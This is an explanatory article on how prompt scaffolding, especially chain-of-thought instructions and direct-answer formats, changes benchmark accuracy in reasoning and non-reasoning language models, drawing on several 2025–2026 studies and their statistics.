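# How much prompt scaffolding matters for reasoning and non-reasoning language models

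## What are prompt scaffolding and reasoning models?

A prompt is the text that a language model receives and responds to. People who test language models usually add sentences around the test question, either to get a better answer or to get one that is easier to mark. These additions are the prompt scaffolding. How much they matter may depend on the model. Some models now write out their reasoning before answering whether or not the prompt includes an instruction to do so, while others do it mainly when instructed.

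Take a question about fractions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Slightly reworded, the bare prompt is:

> By what number should you multiply 10 in order to divide it by 2/3?

With full scaffolding, the same question might look like this:

> You are an expert mathematician. By what number should you multiply 10 in order to divide it by 2/3? Let's think step by step. Write the final answer on the last line, after the word "Answer".

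The opening sentence is a role description, which tells the model who it is. "Let's think step by step" is a chain-of-thought instruction, which asks the model to reason in writing before answering. The last sentence is an output-format requirement, mostly there so that the evaluator's marking program can find the answer (3/2) in the reply. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave a Qwen model the original question with the step-by-step instruction. The model answered correctly in 218 tokens (word pieces).

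An ablation removes one component of a prompt and keeps everything else fixed. Three components allow eight prompts, from one with none of them to one with all three, so an experimenter has to choose where to start. Removing the role description from the full prompt can give a different result from adding it to the bare prompt, because the reasoning instruction may already have the same effect as the role. The measured effect of a role is hard to interpret without knowing what else the prompt contained.

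Scaffolding can also mean an agent scaffold, which is the software around a model, including the tools it can call, the loop that feeds results back to it, its memory, and its retries after a failure. A new agent scaffold can let a model run code or look things up, while new prompt wording changes only what the model reads. Agent software also contains long prompts, so the two often change together, but evidence about the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other. For example, Lin and colleagues (2026), listed in Ariel and colleagues' survey of published claims, found that mid-tier models benefited most from an updated agent scaffold, but this doesn't show whether a role description would also help them. Elicitation is the broader term for an evaluator's choice of prompts, settings and tools to try to bring out what a model can do.

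### From an instruction to a kind of training

The chain-of-thought instruction goes back to 2022. Wei and colleagues introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which places a few solved examples, each with its reasoning written out, before the real question. That same year, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and used the single sentence "Let's think step by step".

Both papers found that the benefit depended on model size. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary, Wei's group found that the method helped only at about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and hurt most models under 10 billion. Kojima's group found that gains grew with size and that smaller models did not benefit. These size thresholds came from 2022 models and no longer hold. The 29 models in Ariel and colleagues' main 2026 panel all have 35 billion parameters or fewer, yet the third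 of them that benefited most from chain-of-thought gained an average of 69 percentage points on a test of grade-school mathematics.

Meanwhile, developers began training models to reason instead of relying on prompts to make them do so. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model to show how much this could achieve, but OpenAI published neither its reasoning text nor its training procedure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released both the weights and the training procedure of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, whose core is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with the known answer, and training strengthens the kind of reasoning that led to correct results. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for accuracy and for following a format that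 put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning before its final answer without being asked.

That reasoning normally goes into a separate channel. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026), a programmer's account of reasoning in open models, explains that it is ordinary text. The model produces a marker, then its reasoning, then another marker, and a parser sends the text between the markers to a separate stream. Commercial services show less of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, Claude models return reasoning in blocks before the answer, but any readable text in those blocks is a summary written by a different model. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought steps" with optional summaries. An evaluator who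 looks only at the visible answer can therefore mistake a reply that took a lot of reasoning for one that took little.

The separate reasoning channel also affects what a prompt can safely request. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse a prompt that tries to get them to show their internal reasoning in the visible answer. An ordinary "think step by step" may well be harmless, but if a benchmark scores refusals as wrong answers, any such refusal would lower the measured accuracy.

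Evaluators can usually adjust how much a model reasons, for example with a reasoning budget, which limits the tokens it may generate before it answers. Google offers such a budget for its Gemini 2.5 models, though it cautions that a model may overshoot or undershoot it. For later models, Google recommends named levels such as "low" and "high". Ronacher found that the effort level in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, is a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. At maximum effort, DwarfStar, software for DeepSeek models, adds a passage calling for very thorough thinking. That passage is close to a chain-of-thought instruction, so a prompt that looks bare to the evaluator may already have some scaffolding in it when it reaches the model.

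A hybrid model has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. In DwarfStar, for example, switching it off places the end-of-reasoning marker at the very start of the reply, so the model goes straight to its answer. "Non-reasoning model" can therefore mean either a model that never had reasoning training or a hybrid model that had it but is running with the mode off. Some models of both kinds write out their working in the visible answer even when prompted to give only the answer.

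### Which models can still run with reasoning off

By late 2026, most of the leading models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's documentation supports this for its strongest models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* supports it for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide.

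| Developer | Reasoning cannot be switched off | Reasoning can be switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 (only at high effort or below), Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

There is less evidence that reasoning cannot be switched off in Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) calls it the company's strongest model, and Real Python's programming tutorial *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes a setting that adjusts how much it thinks. But the table of supported levels in Google's guide stops at Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the claim about Carbon rests on the general statement by Ariel and colleagues.

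Reasoning settings can also fall between on and off. Some Gemini 3 models offer a "minimal" level, which Google says does not guarantee that thinking is off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that stops the reasoning before the answer but keeps short progress updates between tool calls. Even a model with no off switch may not reason every time. Anthropic notes that Claude in its adaptive mode may skip thinking on a simple request. Evaluators therefore have to check the reply as well as the settings to know whether an answer involved reasoning.

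The trend has not run in one direction, either. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 had no "none" setting, while GPT-5.1 used it by default. OpenAI has since removed the setting from its top models. Outside the three companies, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, still ran with its reasoning mode off when Ariel and colleagues tested it. It was the most accurate of their 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, so a model can perform well without its reasoning mode.

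"Non-reasoning" now mostly means an older model, a small model, or one mode of a hybrid, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. If an old, small model gains more from a chain-of-thought instruction than a current flagship does, the cause could be the lack of reasoning training, but it could also be age, size or general ability. Running one hybrid model in both modes removes most of these other explanations, but it cannot show how the model would behave if it had never had reasoning training.

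### Measuring an effect and comparing two effects

For any one model, the effect of a component is a subtraction:

> component effect = accuracy with the component − accuracy without it

The result is in percentage points, and a positive number means the component helps. Ariel and colleagues use a model's "gain" from chain-of-thought to mean this quantity, measured on the same questions with the same prompt template.

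The effect of a chain-of-thought instruction is the accuracy with the instruction minus the accuracy of direct answers, which an evaluator can get in two ways. The evaluator can ask for the answer alone (a requested direct answer), but the model may still reason first. Or the evaluator can write the opening of the answer and cut the model off after a few words (a forced direct answer), which leaves no room for reasoning. The two methods can give different accuracies, and therefore different effects for the same instruction.

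The comparison between the two kinds of model needs a second subtraction:

> difference in effects = component effect in non-reasoning models − component effect in reasoning models

To illustrate the two formulas, suppose a non-reasoning model and a reasoning model each answer 200 questions with and without a chain-of-thought instruction. In the non-reasoning model, the instruction turns 33 wrong answers into right ones and 17 right answers into wrong ones. In the reasoning model, it corrects 18 wrong answers and makes 12 right answers wrong.

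| Invented figures | Without instruction | With instruction | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning model | 62% | 70% | +8 | 1.2 to 14.8 |
| Reasoning model | 88% | 91% | +3 | −2.4 to 8.4 |
| Difference in effects | | | +5 | −3.7 to 13.7 |

These results don't establish that the instruction affects the two models differently. The interval for the non-reasoning model excludes zero and the one for the reasoning model includes it, but only the last row tests the difference between the two effects. If the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors (3.5 and 2.7 points), which is 4.4 points. The resulting interval runs from below zero to almost 14 points, so the data are compatible with a large difference and also with none. The right response would be to test more questions.

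Both models answer the same questions, so a better analysis would compute the difference on each question. A claim about kinds of model, rather than two particular models, needs several models of each kind, because models of the same kind also differ. Ariel and colleagues account for this variation by resampling the models when they compute many of their intervals.

In the invented figures, which model benefits more also depends on how the gain is measured. The reasoning model began at 88%, so it had only 12 points left to gain, while the non-reasoning model had 38. The instruction removed 25% of the reasoning model's errors and 21% of the non-reasoning model's, so the reasoning model benefited more by this measure, even though it gained fewer points. This happens with real data too. The survey by Ariel and colleagues cites a study of a training method by Chung and colleagues (2024), in which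 an 8-billion-parameter model had the larger absolute gain but a 540-billion-parameter model had the larger relative reduction in errors. Prompt ablations usually report percentage points, which are easy to read, but a small effect near the top of a scale is weak evidence that a component has stopped mattering.

Three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics word problems, 1,319 of them in its test set.
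- MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems.
- GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine.

A program can grade all three, which is one reason prompt researchers use them so much. Open-ended writing and long agent tasks have no such simple test of correctness, and there is much less controlled evidence about prompt wording for these tasks.

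## Does removing the instruction to reason step by step hurt non-reasoning models more?

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment on this question so far. They compared eight ways of prompting on the same multiple-choice questions, in eight non-reasoning models and four reasoning models. Adding a chain-of-thought instruction to a prompt for a direct answer raised accuracy by 4.4 points in the non-reasoning models and made no measurable difference in the reasoning models. Results from other experiments are mostly similar, but the size of the gap varies a lot and depends largely on what remains in the prompt once the instruction is removed.

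### Eight prompts on the same questions

The ten datasets in ReasonLab contain 4,348 questions, on subjects from medicine and physics to industrial sensors. The baseline prompt requests a direct answer, consisting only of the answer's letter. Five of the other prompts are reasoning triggers, which get the model to write out some working before answering. The table shows each prompt's effect relative to the baseline, in percentage points.

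| Prompt | What it adds | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical (trigger) | Three similar questions that the model makes up and solves first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve (trigger) | A request to gather information, make a plan and answer step by step | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain-of-thought (trigger) | "Let me think step by step" | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Expert chain-of-thought (trigger) | A similar instruction with a role | +4.25 | −0.50 |
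| Inductive chain-of-thought (trigger) | A request for step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-Generate | A background document that the model writes and then answers from | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Prompt-Repeat | The direct prompt again | −1.15 | −0.39 |

"Non-reasoning" here means that Preet and colleagues asked for reasoning only through the prompt, if at all. The eight non-reasoning models are from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families. The reasoning group has two sizes of GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models, which ran with reasoning on and could use up to 8,192 tokens for it.

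Within each group, every model answered every question under every prompt, and this matching changes the result. Preet and colleagues also ran the direct prompt on 15 other configurations (models with a particular reasoning setting), many of them strong commercial models. With those included, the direct prompt averages 60.79%. The chain-of-thought prompt, which they ran only on the original twelve, averages 58.7%. Comparing these unmatched averages would make the instruction appear to lower scores by about two points.

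The prompts required the answer as a JSON object (a machine-readable format), and a single program took the last such object in every reply. This mattered for the Self-Analogical prompt, because the model answers three practice questions in the same format before the real one. If the program had taken the first object, it would usually have marked a practice answer, and the prompt's accuracy in the non-reasoning models would have dropped from 52.96% to 22.50%. For the other prompts, the choice between first and last object changed accuracy by a tenth of a point on average.

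All five triggers improved accuracy in the non-reasoning models, each with a p-value below one in a million. The plain chain-of-thought instruction beat the direct prompt in 59 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. The elaborate triggers did no better than the simple ones. The best and worst triggers differed by only 0.77 points, and the differences among the five were not significant. Prompt-Repeat, which lengthens the prompt without requesting any reasoning, didn't help, so the triggers' extra length is unlikely to explain the improvement. Preet and colleagues suggest that all five triggers work by getting the model to write a derivation before answering.

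That would also explain the results in the reasoning models, which already write a derivation. No trigger changed their accuracy by more than 0.51 points. Only Self-Generate had a clear effect, and it was harmful, perhaps because the model can write an incorrect background document and then rely on it.

The difference in effects for the plain chain-of-thought instruction follows from the four accuracies:

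> non-reasoning models: 52.68 − 48.27 = +4.41
>
> reasoning models: 70.69 − 70.84 = −0.15
>
> difference in effects: 4.41 − (−0.15) = 4.56, or about 4.6 points

(The table shows −0.14 because Preet and colleagues subtracted before rounding.) By this measure, removing the instruction does hurt non-reasoning models more.

### How far to trust the 4.6 points

The published p-values can be used to estimate roughly how large the effect could be. In the reasoning models, a mean change of −0.14 points with a p-value of 0.76 over 40 combinations of model and dataset implies a standard error of about 0.46 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1.1 to +0.8 points, so the instruction could either lower or raise these models' scores, but a gain of four points is very unlikely.

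For the non-reasoning models, a p-value below one in a million implies a standard error of at most 0.83 points. Combining this with the standard error for the reasoning models gives an interval of roughly 2.7 to 6.4 points for the difference in effects. This calculation treats each pairing of model and dataset as independent, although each model appears in ten pairings. Predictions about new models would be less certain, especially since the reasoning group has only four models from two families.

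The reasoning models also started 23 points higher, which left them less room to improve, but that doesn't account for the whole difference in gains. The instruction removed about 8.5% of the non-reasoning models' errors. If it had removed the same share of the reasoning models' errors, they would have gained 2.5 points, well above the top of their interval.

Other differences between the groups, such as age, size and general ability, are harder to rule out. Some models in the two groups do have similar accuracy, however. With the direct prompt, for example, Llama 4 Maverick, a non-reasoning model, answered 63.55% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning on answered 63.73%. Comparing the instruction's effect on these two models would largely control for general ability, and the records that Preet and colleagues released could be used to do it.

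The choice of models and questions limits the result too. All four reasoning models are open-weight, because Preet and colleagues could not keep the settings of commercially hosted models the same across prompts. All twelve models came out in 2025 or earlier. The averages also weight each dataset equally, so the two smallest, with 30 and 45 questions, account for a fifth of the result despite containing less than 2% of the questions.

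The gain may be larger than 4.4 points on tasks that need a lot of calculation. Preet and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which found that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks. Much of ReasonLab tests knowledge of medicine, science or equipment instead.

The gains from chain-of-thought may also be unreliable in non-reasoning models. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* describes attempts to replicate the benefits of chain-of-thought and several other techniques in older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and the results cast doubt on how well those benefits replicate. In ReasonLab, chain-of-thought helped on average, but the direct prompt did better in 18 of the 80 combinations.

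### Commercial models and repeated trials

An earlier study from the Wharton School covers some of the commercial reasoning models missing from ReasonLab's comparison. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested five non-reasoning and three reasoning models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They ran each question 25 times in each of three conditions:

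- **Direct:** "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- **Step by step:** "Think step by step."
- **Default:** no added instruction about reasoning, and no rule about the format of the answer.

The repeated trials give both a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it gets right all 25 times. The table shows how these changed from the direct to the step-by-step condition.

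| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-reasoning* | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| *Reasoning* | | |
| o4-mini | +3.1 | no notable change |
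| o3-mini | +2.9 | no notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 | −13.1 |

The Wharton School's summary gives these changes with a percent sign, which could mean percentage points or relative changes. The changes in how many questions a model reliably gets right appear to be in percentage points, because all five in the summary correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198. For example, a fall of 17.2 points is 34 questions, and a fall of 13.1 points is 26. A relative change would match a whole number by chance only about one time in five, so five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The average gains are probably in percentage points too, since they use the same notation.

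On that reading, the non-reasoning models gained between 7.7 and 10.6 points on average, and the reasoning models gained 0.9 points. The difference is therefore roughly 7 to 10 points, larger than in ReasonLab. This estimate is imprecise because there were only three reasoning models, and one of them got worse.

The difference may be larger partly because the direct prompt forbids thinking as well as leaving out the instruction to think. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of the instruction with the harm from the ban. The ban can also affect reasoning models. In tests described in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B was told to answer without reasoning while its thinking mode was on, and it left its reasoning section empty on 78% of the questions from AMC 8, a school mathematics competition. If something similar happened with o3-mini and o4-mini, part of their three-point gain came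 from lifting the ban, and the instruction itself helped them even less than the gain suggests. This explanation doesn't apply to ReasonLab's reasoning models, which showed no gain.

The default condition is closer to deleting "Think step by step" from a prompt. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models reason to some extent without an instruction, and that asking those models to do so step by step had little impact. But the default prompt also lacks the format rule, so comparing it with the step-by-step prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. A fourth condition, with the format rule but no mention of reasoning, would have isolated it.

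The instruction looks worse on the other measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy rose, but the number of questions it got right every time fell by 34. Meincke and colleagues explain that step-by-step reasoning can help with hard questions but makes answers more variable, so the model sometimes fails on easy ones. The fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that this also happens with reasoning models. For an application that needs the same correct answer every time, removing the instruction could improve several models of both kinds. Preet and colleagues couldn't detect this in ReasonLab because they collected only one answer per question under each prompt.

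The instruction also slows responses. Step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones in the non-reasoning models (about 5 to 15 extra seconds) and 20% to 80% longer in the reasoning models (about 10 to 20 extra seconds). The instruction therefore added more seconds in the reasoning models, for a smaller average gain.

### Hybrid models with reasoning switched off

Testing the instruction in both modes of one hybrid model would avoid most of these differences between groups. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the non-thinking half of this experiment. With thinking mode switched off in three Qwen3 models, they compared a plain prompt with one that added "Think step by step." The plain prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box but none about whether to reason, so the comparison tests removing the instruction without forbidding reasoning.

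| Dataset | Type of question | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes/no, combining several facts | +5.4 | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no, about a passage | −0.3 | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice, many subjects | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple choice | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −0.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

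Averaged over the six datasets, the instruction added 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest, much less than the 4.4 points in ReasonLab. The models and questions differ, but much of the gap comes from the wording of the comparison prompt. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.5 points compared with the plain prompt, but raised it by 10.8 points compared with a prompt that told the model to answer without any reasoning.

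Differences between the datasets help explain the small gains. On GSM8K and MATH, all three models always wrote something before answering the plain prompt, even with thinking switched off, so the instruction had little to add. The lack of a gain there is surprising, since the instruction has traditionally helped most with mathematics. On StrategyQA, however, 69% to 100% of the replies to the plain prompt contained only an answer, and the instruction helped. Any one model's gain could be off by a few points because StrategyQA has only 687 questions, but all three models improved.

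The instruction doesn't always help models that otherwise give bare answers, though. Almost all replies to the BoolQ questions were also bare, and adding the instruction brought no gain. BoolQ supplies a passage that contains the evidence, so the model may have little to work out.

On StrategyQA, switching thinking on raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 64.9% to 72.2%. With thinking off, the instruction to reason step by step raised it to 70.3%, about three quarters of that gain. In the two larger models, the instruction achieved a little under half of the gain from thinking mode. Comparing prompts only with thinking off can therefore understate what a model can do, even when the prompt includes the instruction.

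Some models don't follow the instruction to reason step by step. Lei and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none", and it still gave mostly bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions when the prompt included "Think step by step". If removing the instruction had little effect on a model like this, it would mean that the instruction had failed to produce visible reasoning, not that reasoning was useless. The opposite failure is also common. Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open-weight models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working.

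Lei and colleagues ran the hybrid models with thinking on using only the plain prompt, so they measured the effect of the instruction only with thinking off. There appears to be no published test that adds and removes the same instruction in both modes of one hybrid model. Such a test would be simple, with four conditions on the same questions. Until someone runs it, the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of model comes from comparing different models.

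### Why reasoning models can still respond to the instruction

The instruction can affect individual reasoning models even if its average effect is near zero. The Wharton results include two gains of about three points and one loss of about the same size. Two other 2026 studies give reasons to expect such variation, although neither compares reasoning models as a group with non-reasoning ones.

A limit on reply length could make an instruction to reason step by step look harmful. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, tested Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a small reasoning model, on 60 selected mathematics questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens. It got 28 right with a chain-of-thought prompt, 33 with a prompt for the answer alone, and 40 with a prompt for concise reasoning. The difference between 28 and 33 is too small to show that the chain-of-thought instruction was harmful. But the limit cut off 34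 of the 60 replies to that prompt, so asking for full reasoning may have made the model run out of tokens before it reached an answer. Even with the prompt for the answer alone, the model reasoned at length, with a median reply of about 1,400 tokens.

Wording can also matter more than ReasonLab suggests. Zhang and Zhang compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with one that requested only terse drafts of each step. On 120 questions, the terse version raised the Phi model's correct answers from 83 to 98 but cut those of Qwen 2.5, a non-reasoning model, from 88 to 56. ReasonLab's five triggers may have given such similar results because none of them limits how much working the model writes. In Zhang and Zhang's comparison, which did limit it, the non-reasoning model depended much more on having room to write.

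In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that changing the prompt reordered the models instead of raising or lowering all their scores together. They tested seven open configurations on four benchmarks with a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought instruction, and a chain-of-thought instruction with worked examples. A Gemma 4 model with the plain prompt had the best overall score, 0.776 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller Gemma 4 model reached 0.758 with the worked examples. However, some of the chain-of-thought prompts still told the model to give only its answer, so they don't all test what happens when a model is asked to reason and has room to do so.

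The worked examples are separate from the instruction. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that putting examples in the prompt (in-context learning) improves reasoning models and reduces unnecessary reasoning. That conclusion is compatible with ReasonLab's, because an example can show the model what kind of solution or answer the evaluator wants, while "think step by step" only tells a reasoning model to do what it already does.

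None of these experiments includes the current flagship reasoning models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The full hybrid test requires turning reasoning off, which some models don't allow, but an evaluator could still measure the effect of adding the step-by-step instruction to a plain prompt. ReasonLab's results suggest an effect close to zero on multiple-choice questions, though the three-point changes in the Wharton study are large enough to matter when comparing models with similar scores.

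## What counts as an answer without reasoning?

Experimenters measure the effect of a chain-of-thought instruction by comparing the model's results with the instruction to its results when it answers directly. If the model reasons even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, removing the instruction removes little of the reasoning, and the measured effect shrinks. Ariel and colleagues liken this to an A/B test in which the control group also gets the change. They checked 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its working before giving its direct answer.

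A small measured effect is therefore ambiguous. Perhaps the model doesn't need to reason on those questions, or perhaps it reasoned in both conditions.

### Asking for an answer and forcing one

The main experiment on this problem dates from November 2026. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models from five families, then six further models, four of which have at least 70 billion parameters, and finally Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. All of them ran with any reasoning mode off. The questions came from GSM8K, from the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Each open-weight model answered every question in three ways:

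- With chain-of-thought, the prompt adds "Let's think step by step."
- For a requested direct answer, the prompt asks for the final answer alone, without working.
- For a forced direct answer, the evaluator sends the same request but also writes the opening of the answer box into the model's reply, and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The experimenters repeated all this with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which vary the wording and layout of the instructions but keep the question and the answer format. They averaged each model's gain over the templates so that an odd phrase in one template could not determine the result.

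When the prompt for the earlier question about dividing 10 by 2/3 asked for only the final answer, a Qwen model used 84 tokens, explaining the rule about reciprocals before giving 3/2. With the answer box already open, the same model wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. A study that relied only on asking for the final answer would have concluded that the model could solve this problem without reasoning.

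### How often models reason anyway

Ariel and colleagues estimated the amount of reasoning in the requested answers by counting tokens. They call a requested answer long if it runs past 16 tokens, which is the most a forced answer may contain. Each model then has a share of long answers, w:

> w = number of long requested answers ÷ number of requested answers

On average, w was 43% on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

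Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so Claude Opus 5 judged whether 2,525 of the answers contained at least one step toward the answer that the question doesn't state, such as a calculation or a deduction. At most 1% of the short answers contained such a step. Among the long answers, 68% did on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. So w overstates how often a model reasons, but on these benchmarks it misses very little reasoning.

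The long answers also scored more like reasoned ones. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct, while the same models on the same questions got 46.9% right with chain-of-thought and 17.7% right with forced answers. Short requested answers scored 24.3%, close to the 27.9% for the corresponding forced answers. Models were also more likely to answer at length when the question was hard, which is where reasoning can help most.

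### Qwen4-Max and the corrected gain

These results suggest an approximation. Suppose that a model's long requested answers are as accurate as its chain-of-thought answers, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Then:

> requested accuracy = w × chain-of-thought accuracy + (1 − w) × forced accuracy

Subtracting this from the chain-of-thought accuracy gives:

> gain against requested answers = (1 − w) × gain against forced answers

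Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. It uses only forced answers and a count of answer lengths to predict what an evaluator would measure with requested answers.

The difference can be large, as it was for Qwen4-Max. On the 398 MATH-500 problems, the model gave long answers to 79% of requests for the final answer. Its chain-of-thought score was 2.7 points higher than its score with requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points higher than its score with forced answers (12.5 to 19.5). The corrected gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7, so most of the gap between the two gains comes from the long answers. The judge read 80 of the model's long answers to mathematics questions and found a reasoning step in every one.

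The model also answered 100 questions from each benchmark under all 24 templates:

| Qwen4-Max | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers (w) | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Requested accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| Forced accuracy | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Gain against requested answers | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Gain against forced answers | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
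| Corrected gain | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

With forced answers, a strong model's error rate on MATH-500 is 16.1%, against 1.1% with chain-of-thought. The model would seem to hardly need written reasoning for competition mathematics if we looked only at its requested answers.

### Which of two models gains more

Since w varies so much, the choice of direct answer can change which of two models appears to benefit more. Two of the larger models in the experiment make a neat pair on GSM8K. (These figures also count correct answers in the wrong format.)

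| Model | w | Requested | Forced | Chain-of-thought | Gain against requested | Gain against forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 56.4% | 34.5% | 95.1% | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.4 | 40.6 |

Llama gains 20 points more than Mistral when the baseline is forced answers, but the two gains are almost identical, with Mistral's slightly larger, when the baseline is requested answers. The results differ because Llama reached its 56.4% on requested answers partly by reasoning, and it lost 22 points when it had no room to reason.

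Among the panel's 29 models, switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of gains in 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Some of these reversals are trivial because the two models had nearly equal gains to begin with. But on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both methods also flipped. Changing only the template flipped just 4% to 8% of pairs, so ordinary sensitivity to prompt format doesn't explain the result. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. When Ariel and colleagues resampled the models, the 95% intervals for the share of pairs that flipped ran from roughly a tenth to a third or more. Among the six further models, 9 of 45 pairs flipped across the three benchmarks, but only 3 of the 28 pairs that differed by more than 5 points did.

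Requested answers are also sensitive to wording. The experimenters wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On GSM8K, the average advantage of requested over forced answers ranged from 6.8 to 17.8 points across the versions. The models whose w changed most became more accurate whenever they wrote more, while their forced accuracy stayed flat. Rewording the request flipped 13% of GSM8K pairs under the requested method and 1% under the forced one.

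Two further versions tested the extremes. With no instruction about showing working, every model answered every GSM8K question at length, and the two methods disagreed on 49.8% of pairs, about what chance would produce. When the prompt banned any working, the methods still disagreed on 16.3%. Several of the published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues listed gave the model only the question and treated its reply as the direct answer.

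The problem extends to other kinds of prompt content. A five-shot prompt shows five questions with their answers, but no working, before the real question. On GSM8K, these examples lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points but raised that of forced answers by 2.9 points. The examples seem to have led the models to answer briefly, since w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. With requested answers, then, the examples removed reasoning that the models would otherwise have done. Forced answers already excluded that reasoning, so the examples gave a modest benefit.

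### What a wrong comparison costs

Ariel and colleagues considered how these rankings would affect a team that can afford chain-of-thought for only one model in three. The team uses it for the models that gain most and asks the rest for the final answer. If the team ranks models by their gains against forced answers instead of requested ones, the gain per chosen model is 8.8 points lower on GSM8K, 13.1 lower on MATH-500 and 3.0 lower on BIG-Bench Hard. The best possible third gained 69, 56 and 26 points on these benchmarks. Choosing by requested answers and then running the models with forced ones reduced the gain by 2.4 to 3.0 points.

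Choosing by the corrected gain instead of the uncorrected forced gain recovers most of the loss. The shortfall against the best possible choice fell from 13.2 points to 0.8 on MATH-500 and from 9.8 to 2.4 on GSM8K. Counting w on 50 questions gave nearly the same values as the full run, so it takes little work.

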